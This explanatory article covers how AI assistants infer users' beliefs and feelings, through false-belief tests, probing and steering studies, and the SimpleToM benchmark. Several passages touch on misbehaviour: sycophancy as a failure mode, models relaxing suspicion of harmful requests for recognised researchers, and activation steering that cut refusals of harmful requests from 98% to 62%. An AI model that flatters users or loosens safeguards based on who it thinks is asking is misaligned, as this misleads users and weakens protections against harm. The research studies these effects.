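# Why AI assistants misjudge what users believe and feel, and what it costs in working together

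## What it means for an assistant to model its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. They base each reply on the user's message and any other information they have about the user. Often the message is enough, as when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol. In other cases, a good reply depends on things the message leaves out or gets wrong, such as what the user already knows, what they have misunderstood and how upset they are. Psychologists and linguists have long studied how people infer these things about one another. More recently, computer scientists have begun to study how well language models, the programs behind AI assistants, infer them about users.

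In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop writes to an assistant late on a Friday because the shop has stopped taking orders. She pastes in the error message and says she must have broken the configuration file, which she has already edited three times. She is terrified of losing the weekend's sales and asks how to restore the file's default settings. The assistant replies with seven correct steps. She follows them, but the shop is still down, because the fault is in a library (a package of ready-made code that the shop's software uses) that updated itself that afternoon. The reset has also wiped her payment settings. The assistant answered her question without correcting her mistaken belief that the configuration file was at fault, and she was too frightened to stop and check it. A better reply would have told her that the error message pointed to the library, and that she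 should save a copy of the file before changing it again.

### Mental states and the false-belief test

A mental state is what a person believes, knows, wants, intends or feels at a given moment. The shop owner wants her shop working, intends to reset a file and is afraid. She also holds a false belief, meaning that she believes something untrue. Other people can't observe these states directly, so they infer them from what she writes and does. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict or judge what they do.

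The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box, which in one version held heavy cement blocks. A trainer then gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the blocks.

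Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the banana) and some knowledge of how to get it. They conceded that she might instead have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life. They also could not rule out that she had put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there, which requires understanding what he wants but not what he knows. The reply to the shop owner was limited in much the same way, because it served her stated purpose but took no account of what she had wrong.

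These explanations are hard to tell apart when everyone's beliefs are true, because a subject who simply knows the facts will then predict behaviour quite well. The psychologists Wimmer and Perner addressed this problem in 1983 with the false-belief test. A child watches a character put an object in one place, sees the object moved while the character is away, and has to say where the character will look for it (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

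In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls to act out the best-known version, the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was first. Of 27 preschool children, who were about four and a half on average, 23 passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both.

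Every child got the control questions right, so poor memory cannot explain the failures. In the second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed consistently pointed there instead of to where Sally believed it was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, although four of the twenty passed both trials. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes the development of autistic children as seriously delayed.

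Wellman also places the false-belief test within a longer sequence. Preschool children in North America and Europe first grasp that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can believe something false, and finally that a person can feel one thing and show another. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. Passing one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of being able to pass the others. This matters for an AI assistant because its users may write calmly when they don't feel calm.

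All these tests use direct questions, so they measure explicit theory of mind ("literal" in some papers), which is the ability to answer correctly when asked what someone knows, believes or feels. Applied theory of mind ("functional" in some papers) is the ability to use that knowledge unprompted to predict, judge or respond. Only applied theory of mind would have helped the shop owner, because she never asks the assistant what she believes.

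### Common ground

People in conversation also rely on common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, and must also believe that the other expects it and that both of them realise this. Otherwise, either might reasonably stay at home.

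Clark separates two sources of common ground. Personal common ground comes from experiences two people have had together, including their current conversation. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, so two paediatricians who have just met can take a great deal of medicine for granted. In Clark's account, a chatbot is poorly placed to establish either kind. It has no biography to share, and the only community it shares with English-speaking users is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist may wonder whether to discuss leptons with it as they would with a colleague. The chatbot may know plenty about leptons, but it and the physicist can't tell what the other is taking for granted as easily as two colleagues could.

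Speakers repair such gaps as they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. The participants work towards the mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their current purposes. To establish that belief, the listener must give some sign of having understood. A nod or an "uh huh" can be enough, and so can a fitting reply, since an answer that suits the question usually shows that the listener understood it.

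That last kind of evidence, a fitting next turn, deserves some suspicion when the listener is an assistant, because language models are very good at producing one. The seven steps suited the shop owner's question, so she had good reason to think the assistant had understood her situation and agreed that the file was the problem.

### What an assistant has to go on

Developers make an assistant in two broad stages. In the first, a language model learns from huge quantities of writing to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. The second stage, post-training, turns this model into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann describe its main steps: the model trains on examples of instructions and suitable responses, human raters label its outputs by how well they match the desired behaviour, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more common.

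Neither stage requires a separate component that records what the user believes. Both provide some indirect reward for tracking those beliefs, since a writer's beliefs and mood affect which words come next, and raters may prefer replies that suit the person asking. But raters score only the reply, so someone whose own shop is working could give a high score to clear, courteous instructions for resetting a file.

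An assistant has less evidence about its user than people usually have about each other. It has the current message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any files or error messages the user has pasted in. Some assistants also store notes from past conversations. Many models can now process images and sound, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, but in an ordinary typed exchange the assistant can't see the user's face or surroundings or hear their tone of voice. Typed chat therefore lacks three of the features Clark and Brennan list for communication media, namely visibility, a shared physical setting and audibility. Its advantage over speech is that the words stay on the screen and both sides can go back to them.

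An assistant may build a user model from this evidence. A user model is whatever information about the user's mental state and background the assistant holds and can use in its reply, whether or not it writes that information down. It is distinct from the language model, which is the program that holds the information. Background covers fairly lasting things such as age, occupation and expertise, while a mental state can change from one message to the next. This definition does not require the assistant to understand the user as a friend would, and researchers remain divided on whether assistants do.

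### Inferring a belief from what a user does

There is a standard mathematical account of how an observer should get from actions to beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, set it out as a model of how people reason about one another. It starts from the assumption that people act sensibly by their own lights, choosing what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. With that assumption an observer who knew a person's beliefs and desires could predict their actions. The observer then runs the prediction backwards. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives the rule in a general form that covers any mental state; for a belief *b* it comes to this:

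P(*b* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *b*) × P(*b*)

The left side is the probability that the user holds belief *b*, given what they have done. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right side is the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that belief would act this way, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability assigned to the belief before seeing the user act. Dividing each result by the total over all the candidate beliefs makes the probabilities add up to one.

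*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to assistants and their users, and builds a benchmark called SynchToM on it. The prior represents misconceptions common among people who share the user's goal and see the same error. To illustrate the likelihood, the paper describes a user who keeps checking a correct configuration, which makes sense only if the user suspects it is wrong.

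An example with invented numbers shows how fast the evidence can build up. A user with failing code edits the configuration file three times. Suppose the user believes either that the configuration is wrong or that a library is wrong, and each belief starts with a probability of 0.5. A user who suspects the configuration makes each edit with probability 0.8, and one who suspects a library does so with probability 0.2. In either case, the edits are independent of one another.

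| Edits seen | Likelihood if the user suspects the configuration | Likelihood if the user suspects a library | Probability that the user suspects the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.985 |

The last figure, 0.512 divided by 0.520, is the probability that the user believes the configuration is wrong. It doesn't measure whether the configuration is wrong, so the assistant needs other evidence for that, such as the error message. If the message strongly suggests that a library is at fault, the assistant can be almost certain both that the user suspects the configuration and that the user is mistaken. A user's opinion can be evidence about the fault, particularly if the user is an experienced engineer, but to use it the assistant must also estimate how often such users are right.

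The result also depends on assumptions that often fail in real conversations. If the user was copying three edits from one online tutorial, the edits reflect a single decision, and the probability should stay near 0.8. The list of candidate explanations matters even more. A third candidate could be that the user has no idea what is wrong and is changing the only file they know how to open. If all three candidates have equal priors and this one also gives each edit a probability of 0.8, the probability that the user suspects the configuration drops to just under a half. Further edits would never separate the two leading explanations, since both predict them equally well. Asking the user why they went to that file might settle it in one turn.

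People's desires also complicate the inference, because a user may edit a setting out of preference rather than to fix a fault. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a model that infers beliefs, desires and percepts (what the person has been able to see) jointly. An assistant doesn't have to do these calculations explicitly. Ruan and colleagues treat their formula as a description of the ideal and leave it to experiments to test how close actual models come.

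### Where the process can break

Things can go wrong at several points between the user's message and the reply, and the shop owner's case can illustrate each one.

The assistant may form no usable picture of the user. Her three edits and her fear are in the text, but the assistant keeps no information about them in a form that could affect its reply. Or it may form a picture and not act on it. If asked what this user thinks is broken, it would answer "the configuration file" and add that the error message suggests otherwise, but without that question it lists the steps for a reset. The two failures look the same to an observer, but fixing the first would require a better picture of the user, while fixing the second would require getting the assistant to use the picture it has.

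The assistant may also confuse the user's belief with the facts. It may assume the file is broken because she believes it is. Or, like the children who pointed to the pocket, it may reply as though she already knew about the library because the library is in fact the cause. It may also fail at belief acknowledgment, which means recognising that a user holds a belief whether or not the belief is true. If she writes that she believes the file is broken and then asks what she believes, the assistant should answer that she believes the file is broken, rather than tell her that the file is fine.

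Finally, the assistant's picture of the user may be right at first and then go out of date. Suppose she replies that she has found the library update and undone it, and now wants to understand what happened. If the assistant keeps reassuring her and explaining configuration files, it is responding to what she felt and needed ten minutes earlier.

Giving the user's view too much weight is also a failure. An assistant could correctly detect that she suspects the file and is frightened, then use both facts to agree with her warmly and at length. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Her fear is a reason to keep the reply short and put the safest step first, but it has no bearing on which component failed.

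## Whether language models hold an internal picture of the user

An assistant would send the shop owner the seven steps for a reset whether it had formed no picture of her or had formed one and ignored it. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the numbers the language model computes between her message and its reply. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property, such as the user's age, from those numbers.

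### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations, about four thousand of them in many of the smaller models that researchers study. To build a probe for whether a user is over 65, a researcher collects conversations with users of known age, runs the model on them and records the activations at a fixed point, often the last token before the reply. The simplest kind of probe then computes

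p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its matching weight, and *b* is a constant added to that sum. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, *p*, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the user is over 65. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the older users and low for the others, but doesn't change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used in training.

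A good score means that the activations contain information about age that a weighted sum can pick out, but the model may not use it. Researchers often test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of *w*, or of some other direction, to the activations while the model is writing. This raises *p*, and they check whether the reply changes as it would for an older user.

### The dashboard study and its reanalysis

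Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to argue that a chatbot has a user model. They tested Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, on conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat itself played a user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. One set of probes, the reading probes, used the model's activations after an added prompt about the user and identified the four attributes with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A second set, the control probes, used activations from the end of the user's own message and reached 0.91 to 0.96.

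The researchers then steered the model with both sets of probes, using 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies. The control probes, though worse at reading, produced the intended difference in 93% to 100% of cases, against 80% to 93% for the reading probes. In the paper's examples, changing the user's supposed socioeconomic status altered the model's advice about flights to Hawaii and a holiday in the Maldives.

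Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings were correct 78% of the time. Even the wrong readings tended to match how the model was treating the person, as one would expect if the probes had found the model's assumptions about its users.

The accuracies are much weaker evidence than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a classifier could do without a language model, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters from the same conversations. Such a classifier can learn from the word "grandchildren" alone, for example, that a user is probably not a teenager.

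| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Counts from the user's turns | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.98 | no data | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

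When the classifier used counts from the whole conversation, it scored 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe fell within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored below it. Some of the classifier's signal was the style of the model playing the user, because counts predicted less well when training and test conversations came from different models (fourth column).

Garg expresses such comparisons as a share of the available headroom:

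share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple features of the text already achieve, and the ceiling is the best possible score. For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the probe scores 0.94, so even with a ceiling of 1, the probe covers only about two of the eight points between them. When the gap is this narrow, small differences in score change this ratio greatly, so Garg relies on the raw scores instead. These accuracies can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, because the role-played users were written to give their attributes away.

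This objection applies only partly to the steering results. Only the activations changed, so the user's wording cannot explain why the replies differed. Llama-2-Chat evidently contains directions that push its replies towards what would suit a richer or younger person. It is less clear whether those directions make up a picture of the user. Chen and colleagues derived them from the same role-played conversations, in which a user's wealth, topics and style are correlated. Steering towards "upper class" might just make the model more likely to talk about luxury, much as adding the word "luxury" to the prompt would.

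Their main comparison also lacks a random direction of equal size as a control. That matters less, since adding a random direction is unlikely to make replies fit a chosen attribute nine times out of ten. A bigger gap is that adding a direction shows that the model can respond to it, but not how much the model relies on it without the intervention.

### Extracting what a model assumes

Another problem with probes trained on users' real attributes is that a model can be wrong about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore looked for what they call a revealed belief, the assumption about the user that a model's replies imply. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a reply in euros suggests that the model assumes the user is in France. In the experiments, GPT-4.1-mini judged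 which assumption each reply reflected.

The team at the research organisation Transluce worked with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each, they trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in the original's activations and answers questions about them in plain language, such as which nationality the model attributes to the user. They trained the decoders on up to about 109,000 synthetic prompts, keeping a prompt only if the model's reply revealed the intended assumption about the user.

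They tested the decoders on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. For the smaller model, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did. For the larger model, the decoder got 47% of users' genders right, while two ways of asking directly got 26% and 6%. Gender is a sensitive thing to guess aloud, so a model that refuses to name it may still have assumed one.

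These figures are all far below the 94% that Chen and colleagues reported for gender in role-played conversations. Real users reveal less about themselves. The team also had trouble finding follow-up questions that didn't distort the result. For example, when asked for a story about "me", Llama nearly always made the main character a woman. For real conversations, the team could measure revealed beliefs only for gender, and only in the smaller model.

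Choi and colleagues also altered activations until the decoder gave a different answer, then checked whether the model's replies changed to match. They usually did if the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read a single middle layer identified attributes about as well, but edits based on it steered the replies poorly. In a separate check, the researchers found small groups of neurons linked to France, India and South Korea and amplified them. Both the model's replies and the decoder's answers shifted towards the chosen country, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also from Transluce, identifies user attributes with a decoder that must work from a short list of active concepts, which makes its answers easier to inspect.

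*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines reading and steering in one method, which uses two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy processes a conversation, and a learned map compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second map adds these to the activations of the other copy, which gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether they are stressed, sad or excited. Training adjusts both maps so that the second copy answers as the model would if given the conversation. The second copy gets all its information about this user through the 128 numbers. The researchers trained the maps on about 50,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts, covering 13 user attributes and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

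To change an assumption about the user, say from male to female, they added the difference between the two groups' average user vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user. The same procedure on the raw activations flipped 21%, and a random vector of equal size flipped 13%. The gains over raw activations were smaller on OLMo-3-7B (23 percentage points) and Qwen3-8B (13 points), and on Qwen3-8B random vectors alone flipped 27% of answers. On Llama, changing one attribute also flipped answers about the others 37% of the time.

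That comparison favours the new method, because its training rewarded it for changing these multiple-choice answers. A second experiment on Llama is more persuasive, since the training did not involve refusals. Holmov and colleagues kept a set of harmful requests fixed and shifted the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign, which lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 62%. Random vectors had a much weaker effect, and changing the user's supposed gender did little more than they did. However, the direction for intent was almost the same as the directions for hostility, scepticism towards AI and low tolerance for errors, so it may partly encode how dangerous a conversation looks, regardless of who the user is.

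The study also casts doubt on training probes with artificial data. Probes trained on messages that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the assumptions the models formed in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on those assumptions. (The score weights rare and common answers equally.) The average of all the user vectors, which serves as a default user, was a middle-income European man who was apolitical, well-meaning and, unlike the frightened shop owner, calm. The models were highly confident only that he was well-meaning.

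Less work of this kind has been done on the largest models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They applied this to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it had assumed the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the assumption appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. This outside confirmation matters because the descriptions often contain false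 details. Even so, the model may have been representing the language of its coming reply more than the user.

Replies from newer models also depend on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can work out a user's identity from an e-mail address or, for some authors, from writing style. With certain AI researchers, the models could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The size of the effect varied by model and person.

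### Other people's beliefs and feelings

Nationality and gender are background facts, but the shop owner's trouble began with a false belief. The evidence on how models represent beliefs internally comes mainly from stories about other people. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two small models of the time, with one probe for what the main character believed and another for what an all-knowing reader would believe. Both beliefs could be read from the activations, but the representations were biased towards the all-knowing reader's belief, a little like the answers of the children who pointed to the experimenter's pocket.

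*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the approach to models that process video and found that simple probes could separate true from false beliefs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these representations improve with model size and training to follow instructions, but the representations of other people's beliefs remain sensitive to changes in the prompt. Garg's objection could also apply here. If the stories differ in a phrase such as "did not see", a word count might identify the false belief without any reasoning about the character.

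The most detailed study of emotions in language models is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get one vector per emotion. These vectors were also active on user messages that never named a feeling. For example, a message about a dog that had died that morning activated the "sad" vector.

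The researchers also tried to rule out the influence of wording. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, they varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings changed with it, which a count of ordinary words would have missed. But the user expresses no fear at any dose, and the researchers took the readings just before the assistant's reply. The readings could reflect the danger of the situation or the tone of the coming answer as easily as the user's state of mind.

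Sofroniew and colleagues found distinct representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given token and don't keep a lasting record of anyone's mood. Claude can still attend to earlier tokens and recover how the user seemed to feel, so an assistant could track a user's mood without storing it in one place. A probe applied to a single token may therefore miss that mood.

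### Readings that shift during a conversation

A language model also has to update its picture of the user as the user changes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a study of Llama-3.2 3B published on a web forum, found that the model's internal estimate of the user's age usually changed within about one turn when a user of a different age took over, and immediately if the message announced the switch.

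What a probe measures may also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. They included examples in which the user had asked for opposite answers, so that the probe would not simply track what the model was supposed to say. Then they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The probe still classified basic science correctly, but its readings reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Steering the model along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

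Some contexts have less effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of personas, reports that prompting a model to speak as a historical figure left its internal representations of truth largely unchanged, while more thorough character training began to shift them. Lampinen and colleagues saw much weaker changes when the context was plainly presented as a science-fiction story. Neither study tested user attributes, but a probe for a user's beliefs that works on opening messages still needs to be retested later in the conversation, particularly if the conversation has been about those beliefs.

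### What would count as proof

In another probing result that Garg re-examined, the probes passed the wording test. Earlier researchers had trained them to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to statements about Spanish translations. A classifier based on wording scored 0.49 on the translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97. The wording of the number statements didn't help classify the translations, so the probes must have picked up something the model had computed.

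A test of user models could follow the same plan. Each message should contain enough information to infer the user's belief, but no particular word should reveal it. Suppose two users still get an error, one after editing a file and then restarting the server, the other after restarting the server and then editing the file. If the server loads its settings only when it starts, the second user may wrongly believe that the edit has taken effect. Both messages can use the same words in a different order. Researchers would vary the phrasing until word and character counts predicted the belief no better than chance, then train a probe on messages about servers and test it on messages about another topic, such as tax forms.

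The next step would be to change the internal value and predict the effect on the reply. If the model now represents the second user as knowing that the edit hasn't loaded, it should stop explaining this and perhaps ask why they haven't restarted. Its own answer about whether the server needs a restart should stay the same, because only the user's belief has changed. Using random vectors or changing unrelated attributes should not have this effect. Removing the value should make the replies to the two users more alike, which would show that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

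Choi et al. and Holmov et al. have done parts of this programme for traits such as gender and country and for apparent intent, but not for a user's mistaken belief about a fact. If a probe passed the wording test but changing or removing the value did not affect the replies, the model would have information about what the user believes without using it.

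## Inferring what someone knows without acting on it

Researchers can also look for unused information by testing a model's behavior. They ask the model what someone knows, then give it a task that depends on the answer. If it does well on the question but badly on the task, it probably had the information and failed to apply it. Most of these tests use short stories about invented characters. They grew out of a dispute over whether language models could pass the false-belief test.

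### The dispute over false beliefs

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven models 40 newly written false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, so she should tell a friend she has found chocolate. Success on an early version of the test was fragile. When Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still put a 95% probability on Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Kosinski then added control stories in which the character knows the truth, and counted a task as solved only if a model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. Scores fell. Under this stricter rule, GPT-4 solved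 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony, although Keller and Eisenmann note that its training data probably included many of the test items. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, contains several kinds of question about who knows what in conversations where someone leaves, misses something and comes back. GPT-4 scored highest at the time, but it got every question about a conversation right in only 12% of cases. In a later rerun that used a sample of the conversations and a different grading method, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, against 87.5% for people in the original study. The newer models were better at identifying what one person believed than at listing everyone who knew a fact.

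Some of the early failures had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that anyone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors went away when the story stated this explicitly. A model that has learned about plastic bags only from text may know too little about them to work out what Sam can see.

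Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers who credited models with theory of mind had mostly checked whether the models' answers matched people's, while sceptics wanted to know whether the models reached those answers in the way people do. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, provide some evidence on the sceptics' question. They found components in Qwen2.5-14B that track both whether a character's belief differs from reality and whether a photograph still matches the scene it shows. Since a photograph has no mind, the model seems to rely partly on a general method for detecting representations that don't match the world, though it may also have methods specific to beliefs.

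It wouldn't matter to the shop owner how the assistant worked out that she was wrong, as long as it used the result. Hu and colleagues mention an early sign that models can fail to do this. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions based on them.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured this gap directly. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable?

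Nobody can see through a Pringles can, so Mary doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, which is reasonable. The question about her awareness tests explicit theory of mind. The questions about her behaviour and whether it was reasonable test applied theory of mind, because they don't prompt the model to consider what Mary knows.

The benchmark has 1,147 such stories and 3,441 questions. The stories cover ten kinds of hidden information, such as faults in second-hand goods, misconduct that nobody witnessed and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the team kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", which a model could use as cues. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025. The table gives the percentage of questions that eight of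 these models answered correctly, and guessing would score 50.

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
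| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Every model tested except GPT-3.5 was right about awareness more than 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower on behaviour, by 34 percentage points for GPT-5, 46 for GPT-4o and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score on behaviour was 84.1%, from o1-preview, an early model that works through a problem in hidden text before answering. Such reasoning doesn't guarantee a good score, since o1 and GPT-5 also use it and did much worse.

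Scores far below 50% on the last question mean the models were consistently wrong. GPT-4o called behaviour like Mary's unreasonable about 85% of the time, as if Mary had the model's information about the mould. A poor grasp of the physical world can't explain this, because the awareness question also requires knowing that cans are opaque, and GPT-4o nearly always answered it correctly.

The wording might still partly explain the low scores. When a very short story opens with mould, readers have some reason to think the mould will matter, and "reasonable" could describe how things turned out for Mary rather than her decision. But when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the last question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, no score exceeded 30%. People who answered questions about a sample of 50 stories were also much more consistent across the three questions than the models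 were.

### What reminders recover

The researchers then tried to help three of the models by asking them to think step by step, by reminding them of their own answer about awareness before asking about behaviour or judgment, or by telling them to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on behaviour, then on judgment.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
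|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Step by step, considering who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and the instruction above | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

General prompts to reason helped only a little, because the reasoning often left out what the person knew. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box to the community garden. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, since the box contained a dangerous snake. When told to consider who was aware of what, it noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to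 help carry the box.

The models could evidently draw the right conclusion once a reminder directed them to what the person knew. It is harder to say how much of that ability they had beforehand, because the reminder also reveals that the question is about awareness. In ordinary use, no one gives the assistant that hint. The shop owner couldn't have told it to consider her mistaken belief about the configuration file, because she didn't know it was mistaken.

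*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports SimpleToM results for three smaller open models and finds the same gap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and a reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact figures vary with the testing method. Showing the model similar questions with their answers raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. It may have picked up a pattern in the answers without getting better at reasoning about people.

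Saxena and colleagues also used three other benchmarks. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points. On DynToM, where mental states change during a story, Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones, though it did poorly on both.

### Predicting real conversations

Mary is a character in a story written by a language model. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. It tested 14 models on two multiple-choice tasks with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

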